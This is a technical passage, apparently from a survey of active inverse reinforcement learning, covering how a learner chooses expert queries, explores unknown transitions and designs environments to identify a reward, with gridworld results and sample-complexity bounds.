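The information gain $I(a; r \mid s, \mathcal{D}_n)$ is how much the learner would find out about the reward. The other term is the expert's randomness, which remains even if the learner knows the reward exactly. Bajgar and colleagues tested the rule in a gridworld with a jail that the expert cannot leave. All five actions there have the same effect, so a soft-optimal expert chooses each with probability 1/5. This gives the highest possible entropy, about 2.3 bits per step, but no information about the reward. The learner therefore keeps asking the expert to start in the jail and never learns anything from the answers.

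### Learning the reward or learning to act

Bajgar and colleagues avoid this trap by using the information gain itself. If the goal is to recover the reward, the learner picks the starting state with the highest expected information gain about $r$:

$$\alpha^{\text{Reward-EIG}}(s_0) = I(\tau; r \mid s_0, \mathcal{D}_n).$$

The jail scores zero because nothing the expert does there depends on the reward. However, a learner that only needs to act well may still waste queries under this rule.

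*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a robot that collects food for a person. The robot can take only four steps and can ask the person to rate any of four foods. Only two routes could be optimal, and both pass the cherry and miss the pear, so the robot can solve the task by asking about only the apple and the corn. A robot that tries to learn the whole reward asks about all four foods.

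Their rule first finds the two plausibly optimal policies whose difference in expected reward is most uncertain, then picks the query with the highest expected information gain about that difference. Expected reward is linear in occupancy, so if both policies collect a food equally often, its reward cancels out of the difference. The expert in this work gives ratings or comparisons, not demonstrations, but the reason for ignoring the cherry applies to demonstrations too.

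Bajgar and colleagues show that a learner can miss useful questions if it only seeks information about its own suboptimality. Suppose one action is worth 0, and two others are worth 50 and −100, but the learner does not know which is which. Choosing between those two at random would be worth −25 on average, so the learner takes the safe action. It already knows that this is exactly 50 worse than the best action, so learning which action is worth 50 would tell it nothing new about the size of its loss, even though it could then choose that action.

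### PAC-EIG

Their solution is to compare the learner's action with each alternative separately. If the learner's current policy is $\pi$, its immediate loss relative to action $a$ is

$$L(s,a) = \max\left\{0,\; Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi(s))\right\}.$$

In the example, the loss relative to each risky action is either 0 or 50, so there is something to learn.

The target is a policy that is probably approximately correct, or PAC. This means that, according to the posterior, its suboptimality is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For every state and action, Bajgar and colleagues reduce the immediate loss to a variable with three values:

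$$E_{s,a} = \begin{cases} \text{correct} & \text{if } L(s,a) = 0 \\ \text{approximately correct} & \text{if } 0 < L(s,a) < (1-\gamma)\epsilon \\ \text{not correct} & \text{if } L(s,a) \geq (1-\gamma)\epsilon \end{cases}$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ is there because small losses add up. A policy that loses at most $x$ at each step loses at most $x/(1-\gamma)$ in total. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the learner can therefore afford to lose 0.01 per step. PAC-EIG is the expected information gain about all these variables together:

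$$\alpha^{\text{PAC-EIG}}(s_0) = I(\tau; E \mid s_0, \mathcal{D}_n).$$

To estimate it, the learner draws many samples of $Q^*$ from the posterior and computes $E$ for each. It then simulates the expert's trajectories from $s_0$ and measures how much better it could predict them if it knew $E$. Samples with the same $E$ are treated as the same case, so distinguishing between them adds nothing to the estimate.

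While it is still asking questions, the learner's policy takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state, rather than the one with the highest expected value. In the example above, this would be one of the risky actions. The learner therefore always has a reasonable chance of being right, but until it reaches the target, there is some state where it may be seriously wrong. An answer in that state helps to determine whether the learner is right or seriously wrong there.

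A variant of the rule multiplies the immediate loss in each state by how often the learner's policy visits that state. This keeps the learner from using queries on mistakes in states it rarely visits.

### A guarantee that learning does not stall

The expected number of queries PAC-EIG makes is bounded. If no policy meets the target, then in some state the learner's action loses at least $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ with probability at least $\delta/|\mathcal{S}|$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. When this happens, a soft-optimal expert would choose some better action at least $e^{\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$ times as often as the learner's action, but if the learner is right, the expert would choose that alternative no more often than the learner's action. The expert's answer in that state must therefore provide at least a minimum amount of information. The total information the learner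 can need is limited because the variables in $E$ have only finitely many values.

Dividing the total by the minimum gain per query gives an upper bound on the expected number of queries, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions:

$$\frac{4\log(3)\,|\mathcal{A}|^3(|\mathcal{A}|-1)^4|\mathcal{S}|^2}{\delta\left(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)^2}.$$

For a grid with 100 squares and five actions, with $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the bound is about nine trillion queries. In an experiment with these settings, the version weighted by visits needed about 50. The bound is so loose partly because it assumes the worst case at every step, where the expert chooses the better action only 4% more often than the learner's.

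Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight. Its main value is to show that the learner cannot get stuck, as it can in the jail. The proof assumes that the learner knows the transitions and $\beta$, can ask in any state, and computes the information gain exactly. The target is also defined using the learner's own posterior, so if the prior rules out the true reward, the learner can meet the target and still act badly.

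### Tests on gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues compared the rules on three kinds of grid, with 16 random instances of each. The simulated expert could stay put or move in four directions, and a random action replaced the intended one 10% of the time.

The smallest grid had 36 squares, including the jail, a goal worth 100 and three types of obstacle with unknown penalties. The learner that added up action entropies asked about the jail every time. Learners using Reward-EIG or PAC-EIG found an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 instances.

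On the 100-square grid, every square had its own random reward and the learner's policy always started from one of two squares. By the 50th query, a learner using the weighted version of PAC-EIG had reached zero loss and met the target. Learners using unweighted PAC-EIG, Reward-EIG or the rule of Brown and co-authors did worse. The advantage therefore came from concentrating on squares the policy was likely to visit.

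On a 64-square grid where the policy could start anywhere, Reward-EIG and the PAC rules did about equally well, both at recovering the reward and at acting well. A learner in that setting needs to know what to do almost everywhere, so choosing questions carefully helps less. Brown and co-authors' rule did about as well, despite the example with the entrance and exit. The learner that used action entropy improved little after about 50 queries, because it kept asking about states where several actions were about equally good.

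These tests favour the Bayesian methods in one respect, because the simulated expert followed exactly the noise model that the learner assumed. The grids were also small enough for the learner to recompute its posterior from scratch after every answer.

### When choosing the state hardly helps

Choosing queries carefully helps most when an answer in one state is informative about other states. In *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Melo and Lopes study a learner with a finite list of $N$ candidate rewards. Under each candidate, every state has a single optimal action. The learner generally asks about the state where the candidates disagree most about which action is optimal, giving more weight to candidates that fit the earlier answers. A good query rules out a large share of the candidates, or at least makes them less likely.

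Under certain conditions on how the candidates differ from state to state, the probability of picking the wrong one after $t$ queries is at most

$$N(1-\lambda)^t,$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the expert's noise and on how evenly the queries can divide the candidates. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the learner needs about 94 queries to bring this limit below 5% with a thousand candidates, and about 160 with a million. Bajgar and colleagues present theirs as the first guarantee for active learning from a noisy expert, but Melo and Lopes had already proved this one for a simpler kind of noise, in which the expert is equally likely to make any of the possible mistakes.

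The advantage disappears if the candidates include every possible policy. With 100 states and five actions there are $5^{100}$ policies, and knowing the best action in 99 states would not help the learner predict the best action in the last. The learner then has to ask in every state, and Melo and Lopes conclude that choosing the order offers little hope of more than a negligible saving. In the gridworlds, the rewards of different squares were independent, but the reward of one square affected the best action in the squares around it, so an answer in one square still gave the learner information about others.

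### When the learner does not know where actions lead

So far, the learner has known the transition probabilities. If it has to estimate them, it may draw the wrong conclusion from a correct answer. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the example of a person who prefers a treasure to a carrot but recommends a different path because the treasure is very hard to reach.

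The same can happen at the junction. Suppose the road to C leads there only one time in ten and otherwise ends in a dead end worth nothing. If the expert chooses A, the learner can conclude only that C is worth at most ten times as much as A. If the learner wrongly estimates that the road leads to C two times in ten, it will conclude that C is worth at most five times as much. Its estimate of the feasible reward set will then exclude possible rewards in which C is worth between five and ten times as much as A.

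With a fixed number of steps $H$, the feasible rewards at step $h$ have nearly the same form as in the discounted case:

$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') - A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\left[\text{the expert never takes } a\right].$$

Here $A_h(s,a)$ is the loss from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and the last factor is 1 if the expert never takes $a$ in $s$ at that step and 0 otherwise. The learner has to use estimates $\hat{P}$ and $\hat{\pi}$ in place of the true transitions and the expert's true policy $\pi$. For every feasible reward $r$, Lindner and colleagues show that the estimated set contains a reward $\hat{r}$ with

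$$\left|r_h(s,a) - \hat{r}_h(s,a)\right| \leq A_h(s,a)\left|\pi_h(a \mid s) - \hat{\pi}_h(a \mid s)\right| + \sum_{s'} V_{h+1}(s')\left|P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\right|.$$

An error about the expert makes the learner penalise an action the expert takes, or fail to penalise one the expert avoids. An error about the transitions makes the learner misjudge what the expert expected to happen next. Both errors matter more when many steps remain, because more reward can still be collected.

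Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance between the whole true set and the whole estimated set. The sets are within $\epsilon$ of each other if every reward in one has a counterpart in the other that differs by at most $\epsilon$ in any entry. With rewards between −1 and 1, they show that the distance is at most $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the largest value of

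$$(H-h+1)\left(\left|\mathbf{1}[\pi_h(a \mid s) = 0] - \mathbf{1}[\hat{\pi}_h(a \mid s) = 0]\right| + \sum_{s'}\left|P_h(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{P}_h(s' \mid s,a)\right|\right).$$

With ten steps, the sets are at most 0.18 apart if the policy estimate is correct and the transition errors sum to at most 0.01 for each state and action. If the learner is wrong about whether the expert ever takes some action at the first step, the bound rises to at least 1.82 (the largest possible distance is 2). How often the expert takes the action does not matter, because an exactly optimal expert takes only optimal actions.

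This continuity can disappear when the learner assumes more about the reward. In one example, the reward depends only on the state. The first action leads to a good state slightly more than half the time and otherwise to a bad one, while the second leads to each half the time. The expert takes the first action, which shows that the good state is worth at least as much as the bad one. If the learner estimates the first action's chance of reaching the good state as slightly below half, it concludes the opposite. The feasible sets under the true and estimated probabilities are then at least 1 apart, however small the error. If the reward could also depend on the action, a tiny bonus for the expert's action would explain the choice, and the sets would stay close.

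### Exploring with AceIRL

Lindner and colleagues propose AceIRL (active exploration for inverse reinforcement learning) for this problem. The learner has no simulator that lets it try any action in any state. It starts every run in the same place and must travel to a state to learn about it. In each state it reaches, it observes the expert's recommended action and, after acting, the next state.

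The learner keeps track of how wrong its reward estimate could be. After $n$ visits to a state and action at step $h$, the possible error is

$$C_h(s,a) = (H-h)\,R_{\max}\min\left(1,\; 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ell}{n}}\right),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\ell$ grows only slowly with $n$. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many visits. To work out how errors add up along a route, the learner uses

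$$E_h(s,a) = \min\left((H-h)R_{\max},\; C_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'}\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\max_{a'}E_{h+1}(s',a')\right).$$

This resembles the Bellman equation with uncertainty in place of reward, so ordinary planning methods can find the route with the most uncertainty. A simple version of AceIRL repeatedly follows that route and updates its estimates until the total possible error from the start is at most a quarter of the tolerance $\epsilon$.

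The full version predicts how much the next batch of runs will reduce the uncertainty, instead of going wherever uncertainty is highest now. It also ignores policies that are clearly not optimal, since errors on routes that no good policy would take do little harm. With these changes, it has to solve a convex optimisation problem before each batch to find the best way to explore.

Lindner and colleagues counted how many samples each method needed to bring its loss below 40% of the gap between the best and worst policies. The table gives averages over 50 runs. AceIRL updated its plan after every 50 episodes in the first two environments and after every episode in the others.

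| Environment | Even sampling with a simulator | Random exploration | AceIRL, simple | AceIRL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Chain | 78 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

The full version clearly helped in the two larger problems, where random exploration often fails to reach the informative states, but it made no real difference in the gridworld. The simple version did worse than random exploration on the four paths because it followed the same plan for a whole batch, even after most of the uncertainty where that plan led was gone. The full version also lost much of its advantage when it updated less often, and with 200 runs per batch it needed 16,160 samples on the four paths.

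In the worst case, AceIRL needs on the order of $H^5 R_{\max}^2 SA/\epsilon^2$ samples, ignoring logarithms, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. Sampling with a simulator has a bound of the same order, but in practice a simulator cut the number of samples by a factor of more than five in the two larger problems.

### How many samples the feasible set requires

Metelli and colleagues asked how many samples any method would need to estimate the whole feasible set, even with a simulator. They assumed at first that the learner already knows the expert's policy, so that each sample only shows where an action leads. To get within $\epsilon$ of the true set with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of samples in the hardest problems is at least of the order

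$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right).$$

If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, $H^3$ becomes $H^2$. The brackets contain an extra $S$ because the learner has to estimate the full distribution over next states. The set contains many different rewards, and an error in the probability of reaching some state may be harmless under one reward but serious under another.

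A simple method achieves the same rate up to logarithmic factors. It samples every state, action and step equally often until its estimates are accurate enough. However, the constants in the lower and upper bounds are far apart. With 100 states, five actions, 20 steps, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, the lower bound is about nine million samples and the upper bound about four trillion. The bounds show how the number of samples needed grows with the size of the problem, but they are of little use for deciding how many to collect.

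The number of expert queries can be much smaller. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, the learner only has to ask once per state and step, which makes 2,000 queries in this example. The learner needs more queries if the expert sometimes switches between equally good actions, because it might not see the rarer ones. If the expert takes each of its actions at least 10% of the time, the lower bound is about 11,000 queries. If that minimum is 1%, the lower bound is about 115,000, and without a minimum, no finite number of queries is enough.

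Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, drop the simulator and criticise AceIRL's error measure. They construct problems in which an estimate is perfect by that measure even though its rewards are far from the true feasible set. Their own measure builds two rewards from the same values $V$ and losses $A$, one using the true environment and policy and the other using the estimates. It then averages the difference in value over the states that a policy visits, so states that no policy can reach do not count.

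With this stricter measure, their learner needs on the order of $H^4S^2A/\epsilon^2$ runs of $H$ steps each. They calculate that AceIRL needs about as many by its own, weaker measure when its guarantee has to cover the whole feasible set. They also prove that every method needs at least about $H^3SA\min(S,A)/\epsilon^2$ runs in the hardest problems. The two rates differ only by a factor of $H$ and logarithms when there are at least as many actions as states, but the gap is wider in most environments because they have far more states than actions. The upper bound applies only to tolerances below $H^{-9}(SA)^{-6}$, which is about $10^{-28}$ in the example with 100 states.

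Zhao and colleagues also study a learner that has only a fixed set of recorded runs. The learner subtracts a penalty from its reward estimate wherever it has little data, so that with high probability the estimate never exceeds the true reward. Without the penalty, the learner might head for a place that looks good only because the recordings hardly cover it. If the recordings come from the expert, about $H^3S^2/\epsilon^2$ runs are enough to estimate the rewards accurately along the expert's routes.

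In the version where the learner explores for itself, the expert only has to say whether the learner's latest action is one the expert might have taken, rather than name an action. The learner can then test an action itself instead of waiting for the expert to choose it, so actions the expert rarely takes no longer add to the number of questions needed.

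## Identifying the reward by designing the expert's environment

In a single environment, a learner can discover at most the expert's policy, however carefully it chooses its questions. If the expert always takes the shortest path to square x in a maze, the learner can't find out whether square y is worth anything by asking more questions about that maze, but it might if a few walls were moved.

Amin and Singh let the learner redesign the environment between observations. In each round, which they call an experiment, the learner decides where each action leads, then sees the complete policy of an exactly optimal expert. The states and the expert's reward stay the same throughout. If the learner can choose any transitions, a small number of experiments determines the reward except for its units and zero point, which no change of environment could reveal.

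### Contests and gambles

The algorithm needs only two actions, and the learner can make any others copies of these. The algorithm first finds the best and the worst state. The learner pairs up the states so that, in each pair, one action keeps the expert in its current state and the other moves it to the partner state. If the expert stays in $s$ when it could move to $s'$, then $R(s) \geq R(s')$. The discount factor doesn't affect this comparison, because the expert is choosing which of two rewards to collect forever.

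All the pairs fit into one environment, so a single experiment compares the two states in every pair. The learner then pairs the winners in the next experiment, and repeats this until one state is left. With 100 states this takes seven experiments. The worst state must be among the losers of the first experiment (or tied with one of them), so the learner can look for it in the same seven experiments by also pairing losers with losers.

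At the junction, these contests show that A is the best place and C the worst. The learner can call their rewards 1 and 0, since this only fixes the units and the zero point. To locate B, it builds a junction with two roads. One leads to B for certain. The other leads to C with probability $\alpha$ and to A otherwise, which makes it worth $1-\alpha$. If the expert gambles, B is worth at most $1-\alpha$, and if the expert goes to B, it is worth at least that much. The learner sets each new gamble at the middle of the range that remains:

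| Question | $\alpha$ | Value of the gamble | Expert's choice | Range left for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | gamble | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | B | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.375 | B | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | 0.4375 | gamble | 0.375 to 0.4375 |
| 5 | 0.5938 | 0.4063 | gamble | 0.375 to 0.4063 |
| 6 | 0.6094 | 0.3906 | B | 0.3906 to 0.4063 |
| 7 | 0.6016 | 0.3984 | B | 0.3984 to 0.4063 |

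Each answer halves the range, so after seven questions it is 1/128 wide. An ordinary ranking of the three places would not have shown that B is closer to C than to A.

With more states, the learner runs all these searches in parallel. It makes the best and worst states impossible to leave, and in every other state it offers the expert a choice between staying there and a gamble between those two. Each state has its own $\alpha$, which the learner adjusts after each experiment. For 100 states, seven experiments for the contests and seven for the gambles locate every reward to within 1/128 of the distance between the worst and best rewards. For $d$ states and a tolerance of $\epsilon$, the algorithm needs $O(\log(d/\epsilon))$ experiments, with the $\log d$ term coming from the contests and the $\log(1/\epsilon)$ term from the gambles.

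This is accurate enough for the learner to act well in other environments with the same states. If every reward estimate is off by at most $\epsilon$, the learner misjudges the value of any policy by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the policy it picks falls short of the best policy by at most twice that. If the learner estimates each reward as the middle of its range, the error is at most 1/256. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortfall is then less than 0.08, in an environment where always being in the best state would be worth 10.

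### The same method in economics

Economists have measured preferences with gambles since the 1940s. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that they needed gambles because choices between outcomes that are certain reveal only a ranking. If someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, any utilities in that order fit the choices. Vilfredo Pareto and others concluded that numerical utilities had no secure basis. Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

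Their method assigns utilities of 0 and 1 to two outcomes, then looks for a gamble between them that the person finds exactly as good as a third outcome. If that gamble gives the better outcome with probability 1/5, the third outcome has a utility of 1/5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, but fixing them determines every other utility. Amin and Singh's second stage applies this method to many states at once, using binary search to find the point of indifference.

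Von Neumann and Morgenstern also worked out which preferences make the method valid. One of their conditions, continuity, rules out an expert who prefers A to B but would never risk ending up at C, however small the chance. This expert would answer "B" to every question in the table, and the learner would conclude that B is worth at least 127/128, almost as much as A. The model of an expert who maximises expected reward excludes such preferences.

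### Changing the task reward instead of the roads

Amin and colleagues (2017) do not use gambles. The environment stays fixed, and the learner instead varies a known task reward, which the expert adds to its unknown personal reward. One state is a reference state, which has a personal reward of 0 and which the expert can never leave. In every other state $s$, the expert can either stay or move to the reference state. It stays if the sum of the personal and task rewards in $s$ is positive and leaves if the sum is negative.

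Suppose C is the reference state, and the learner knows only that the personal rewards of A and B lie between −1 and 1. The true values are again 1 and 0.4. In the first demonstration, the task adds nothing and the expert stays in both places, so neither reward is negative. Next, the learner deducts 0.5 in both places. The expert stays at A but leaves B, so A is worth at least 0.5 and B at most 0.5. The learner then deducts 0.75 at A and 0.25 at B, and after that 0.875 and 0.375. The expert stays in both places each time. After these four demonstrations, the learner knows that A is worth between 0.875 and 1, and B between 0.375 and 0.5.

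This takes $O(\log(1/\epsilon))$ demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. A larger environment has more unknown rewards, but each demonstration gives a yes-or-no answer in every state. The number of states matters when the learner must first find the best and worst states, because each comparison covers only two states. The learner can skip that search here because the reference state sets the zero of the reward scale and the known task reward sets its unit.

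The learner can run all the searches in parallel only because, in this environment, what the expert does in one state doesn't affect any other state. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) had already used added rewards in environments without this structure. Its learner might be an online shop that wants customers to write reviews. The shop guesses a customer's reward, offers an incentive that would work if the guess were right, and observes the response. If the customer doesn't act as predicted, the guess was wrong, and the response also rules out many other rewards.

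If each guess is the centre of mass of the rewards still possible, every failure removes at least $1/e$ of their volume, or about 37%. The number of rounds is then at most

$$|\mathcal{S}|\,\log_b\frac{R_{\max}}{\delta}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{1-1/e} \approx 1.58,$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward and $\delta$ the precision the incentives require. For 100 states and a ratio of 128, the bound is about 1,060 rounds. Halving the range of each of 100 rewards divides the volume by $2^{100}$, which takes many cuts of 37%, whereas the parallel search halves all the ranges in one demonstration. In simulations with up to 100 states, Zhang and Parkes needed only about 10 rounds on average with a faster rule for choosing guesses. Their learner could also stop as soon as the incentive worked, without having identified the reward.

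A fixed environment can also make identification impossible. If all three roads at the junction led to B, no task reward would make the expert reveal what A is worth. More generally, the expert's choices cannot reveal a change to the personal reward that alters every policy's value by the same amount. Amin and colleagues show that when the available policies differ enough in where they go, some sequence of $O(d^2\log(d/\epsilon))$ task rewards is enough to identify the personal reward, up to an error that is larger when the policies' occupancies are more alike.

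### Choosing from a limited set of environments

Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic for a learner to impose arbitrary transitions, so they also study a learner restricted to a given set of environments, which may not include the contests or gambles it needs. Such a learner may never identify the reward fully, so they measure its progress by the volume of the feasible reward set.

At the junction, the first answer, "A", leaves a third of the cube of possible rewards. Closing the road to A and seeing the expert go to B reduces this to a sixth of the cube, and the gamble with $\alpha = 0.5$ reduces it to a twelfth.

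The volume that a set of experiments removes is a submodular function of the set, which means that an experiment never removes more after other experiments than it would on its own. Earlier experiments may already have ruled out some of the same rewards. For example, learning that B beats C removes half of the full cube on its own, but only a sixth of the cube if the learner already knows that A is best.

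The learner does not know in advance what the expert will do in a new environment, so Amin and Singh's greedy rule picks the environment where the least informative answer would remove the most volume. Suppose the learner knows that A is best and C is worst. A gamble with $\alpha = 0.5$ removes half of what remains, whatever the expert chooses. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the less informative answer removes only a quarter. The greedy rule therefore picks 0.5, and if every gamble is available, it carries out the same binary search as before.

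Let $\text{OPT}_n$ be the volume that the best possible strategy can guarantee to remove with $n$ experiments. Amin and Singh prove that the greedy rule removes at least $\text{OPT}_n - \epsilon$ if it can run

$$n \ln\frac{\text{OPT}_n}{\epsilon}$$

experiments. The proof shows that each greedy choice closes at least $1/n$ of the remaining gap to $\text{OPT}_n$. Otherwise every environment would have some answer that removed less than that. If the expert always gave those answers, then by submodularity no $n$ environments could close the gap, but the best strategy does close it with $n$. After $B$ experiments, the gap is therefore at most $\text{OPT}_n\, e^{-B/n}$.

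If the total volume is 1, about 46 greedy experiments come within 0.01 of what the best strategy guarantees with 10. But 0.01 is a very loose tolerance when there are many states, because the relevant volumes shrink exponentially with the number of states. With 100 states, halving the range of every reward leaves only $2^{-100}$ of the volume. The number of experiments grows only logarithmically as the tolerance shrinks, but for a tolerance that small, the guarantee still requires up to 69 times as many as the best strategy.

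A small volume also doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, because a thin slice of the cube can stretch from one side to the other. Some of the remaining uncertainty may not matter. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it wastes queries to learn about states that no optimal policy would visit in any available environment. Their learner looks for the environment where its best policy, under its current beliefs about the reward, has the highest average loss. If that loss is zero, the learner can act optimally in every available environment by maximizing the average of the rewards it considers possible, even if it can't tell which of them is the true one.

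### Learning a reward by moving walls

Amin and Singh tested the greedy rule on their 10-by-10 grid, where one square was worth 10 and five others were worth 1 each. The learner could add or remove walls but could not, for instance, make an action carry the expert from one corner to another. It saw the expert's full policy in each maze.

They compared the greedy rule with two random ways of choosing mazes. One placed each wall with probability 0.5. The other drew a separate wall density for each row and column, which gave more varied mazes, some with long open corridors. In each round, the greedy learner drew 10 candidates from these more varied mazes and used 1,000 sampled rewards to estimate how much volume each candidate would remove. All three methods picked their final estimate by the rule from the single-maze test, extended to every maze seen. The errors below are for the square with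 the worst estimate, averaged over 20 simulations.

| Method | Mazes observed | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | 1 | above 5 |
| Better of the two random methods | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy rule | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy rule | 25 | 0.27 |

An error of 0.97 is almost the full value of a lesser square, so a learner could still mistake a square worth 1 for a worthless one, but an error of 0.27 is too small for that mistake. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because typical random mazes provided no further information. By comparison, a learner free to choose any transitions could estimate every reward to within 0.08 on this scale after 14 experiments.

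The final estimate depended on a setting that favors simpler rewards. Amin and Singh set it to 0.5. When they raised it to about 1, the learner began to return the zero reward. At values much smaller than 0.5, the three methods compared in much the same way as they did at 0.5.

Someone who knows the reward and wants to teach it has an easier task, because they can predict the expert's behaviour in each environment. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) list all the inequalities on the reward that feedback in the available environments could provide. Their teacher repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most inequalities not yet covered. On 6-by-6 grids, demonstrations in an average of 4.3 environments covered the whole list. The learner then acted without loss in 10 layouts the teacher had not used, while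 demonstrations chosen at random under the same budget left it with a clear loss. A few well-chosen environments can therefore be enough, but a learner that doesn't know the reward has to find them by trial.

### Counting what the expert has to do

The learner needs so few experiments because it sees the expert's whole policy each time. In the environment that Amin and colleagues use, a single trajectory shows only whether the expert stays in its starting state or leaves. With 100 states, the learner needs eight trajectories for each of 99 states to get every reward to within 1/128. That is about 800 trajectories instead of eight complete policies, even if the learner can choose where each trajectory starts. The saving comes from counting a complete policy as one query, so a person who has to act out every choice would save little effort.

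Amin and Singh also ran their maze experiment with trajectories instead of policies. To keep the computation manageable, their greedy learner assigned arbitrary actions to the states it had not seen and treated the result as the expert's policy. This can rule out the true reward, since the expert may have acted differently in those states.

### Answers close to indifference

A binary search moves towards questions that the expert finds hard. In the last row of the table, B is worth 0.4 and the gamble 0.3984. An exactly optimal expert still chooses correctly, and if the two values were equal, either answer would be consistent with the true reward.

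An expert who makes mistakes only when two options are nearly equal has little effect on the estimate's accuracy. If the expert is reliable whenever the difference is at least 0.05, a wrong answer can occur only at a gamble within 0.05 of B's true value. Later answers then keep the range close to that gamble, so the estimate is off by at most slightly more than 0.05.

A soft-optimal expert is a bigger problem because it also makes mistakes when the difference is large. With $\beta = 5$, it answers the first question in the table correctly 62% of the time, the second 68% and the third 53%. The chance that all three answers are correct is 22%. If the expert wrongly picks B on the first question, the learner permanently rules out every value below 0.5.

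Repeating each question and taking the majority answer would help, but to be right 95% of the time, the learner would have to ask the third question about 700 times and the seventh about 180,000 times. A learner that expects noise should use the frequencies of the answers instead of discarding half the range after each answer. Villin and colleagues' approach to choosing environments is closer to this.

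Real people don't answer consistently either. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* describes a 1949 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered ten Harvard students and five National Guardsmen gambles on a dice version of poker, for small sums of real money. Psychologists already knew that people don't always give the same answer when they compare the same two things repeatedly. Mosteller and Nogee therefore judged indifference by how often a person accepted a gamble, not by a single choice. They concluded that they could measure utility this way.

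A consistent mistake is harder to notice. As Moscati reports, psychologists at the time also found that people distort even simple probabilities. Suppose an expert treats a 50% chance of ending up at C as if it were 60%. The gamble then seems worth 0.4, the same as B, so the learner concludes that B is worth 0.5, and no answer in the search would contradict this.

In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage suggested, as a check, using some measured utilities to predict choices between new gambles. Suppose a person values $600 the same as a gamble with a 60% chance of $1,000 and a 40% chance of $500, and values $1,000 the same as a gamble with a 20% chance of $10,000 and an 80% chance of $500. This person should then value $600 the same as a gamble with a 12% chance of $10,000 and an 88% chance of $500. A learner could use a few experiments for similar tests.

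The version with added task rewards avoids this problem because it involves no gambles, but it requires the expert to weigh the task reward against its own reward exactly as the learner assumes. Zhang and Parkes state this assumption explicitly, and they also assume that the expert does not choose strategically to get better incentives later.

### Building the environment

The expert also has to know how each new environment works and plan well in it. Zhang and Parkes expect people to adjust to a changed environment, but not necessarily at once, so an expert's first action after the learner moves the walls may still be a habit from the old maze. In a simulator, a learner can create a road that leads to C exactly 60.16% of the time, but the expert's choice reveals nothing about B unless the expert understands those odds.

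A learner that acts alongside the expert can sometimes change the expert's environment without building a new one. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), the outcome depends on both agents' actions, so each policy the learner adopts creates a different environment for the expert. The learner can only create environments that its own actions allow, and it has to keep to a policy long enough for the expert to respond.

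## Choosing among a fixed set of environments with a noisy expert

Most learners have to work with a fixed list of environments, such as ten road layouts or a hundred mazes, and with an expert who makes noisy choices. A soft-optimal expert's policy in one environment determines the reward up to potential shaping, which leaves one unknown number per state. Watching the same expert in a second environment can determine those numbers.

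### Writing the same reward twice

Cao and colleagues consider an expert with the same reward in two environments, which may differ in their transitions or their discount factors. Their formula for the reward holds in both, so for every state and action

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi_1(a \mid s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \mathbb{E}_1\left[v_1(s')\right] = \lambda \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + v_2(s) - \gamma_2 \mathbb{E}_2\left[v_2(s')\right].$$

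As before, $\lambda$ is $1/\beta$, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the expert's value functions in the two environments. Rearranging gives

$$v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \mathbb{E}_1\left[v_1(s')\right] - v_2(s) + \gamma_2 \mathbb{E}_2\left[v_2(s')\right] = \lambda \log \frac{\pi_2(a \mid s)}{\pi_1(a \mid s)}.$$

The learner knows the right-hand side, and only $v_1$ and $v_2$ are unknown on the left. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns. On a grid with 100 squares and four actions, there are 400 equations in 200 unknowns. Once the learner has $v_1$, the first formula gives the reward.

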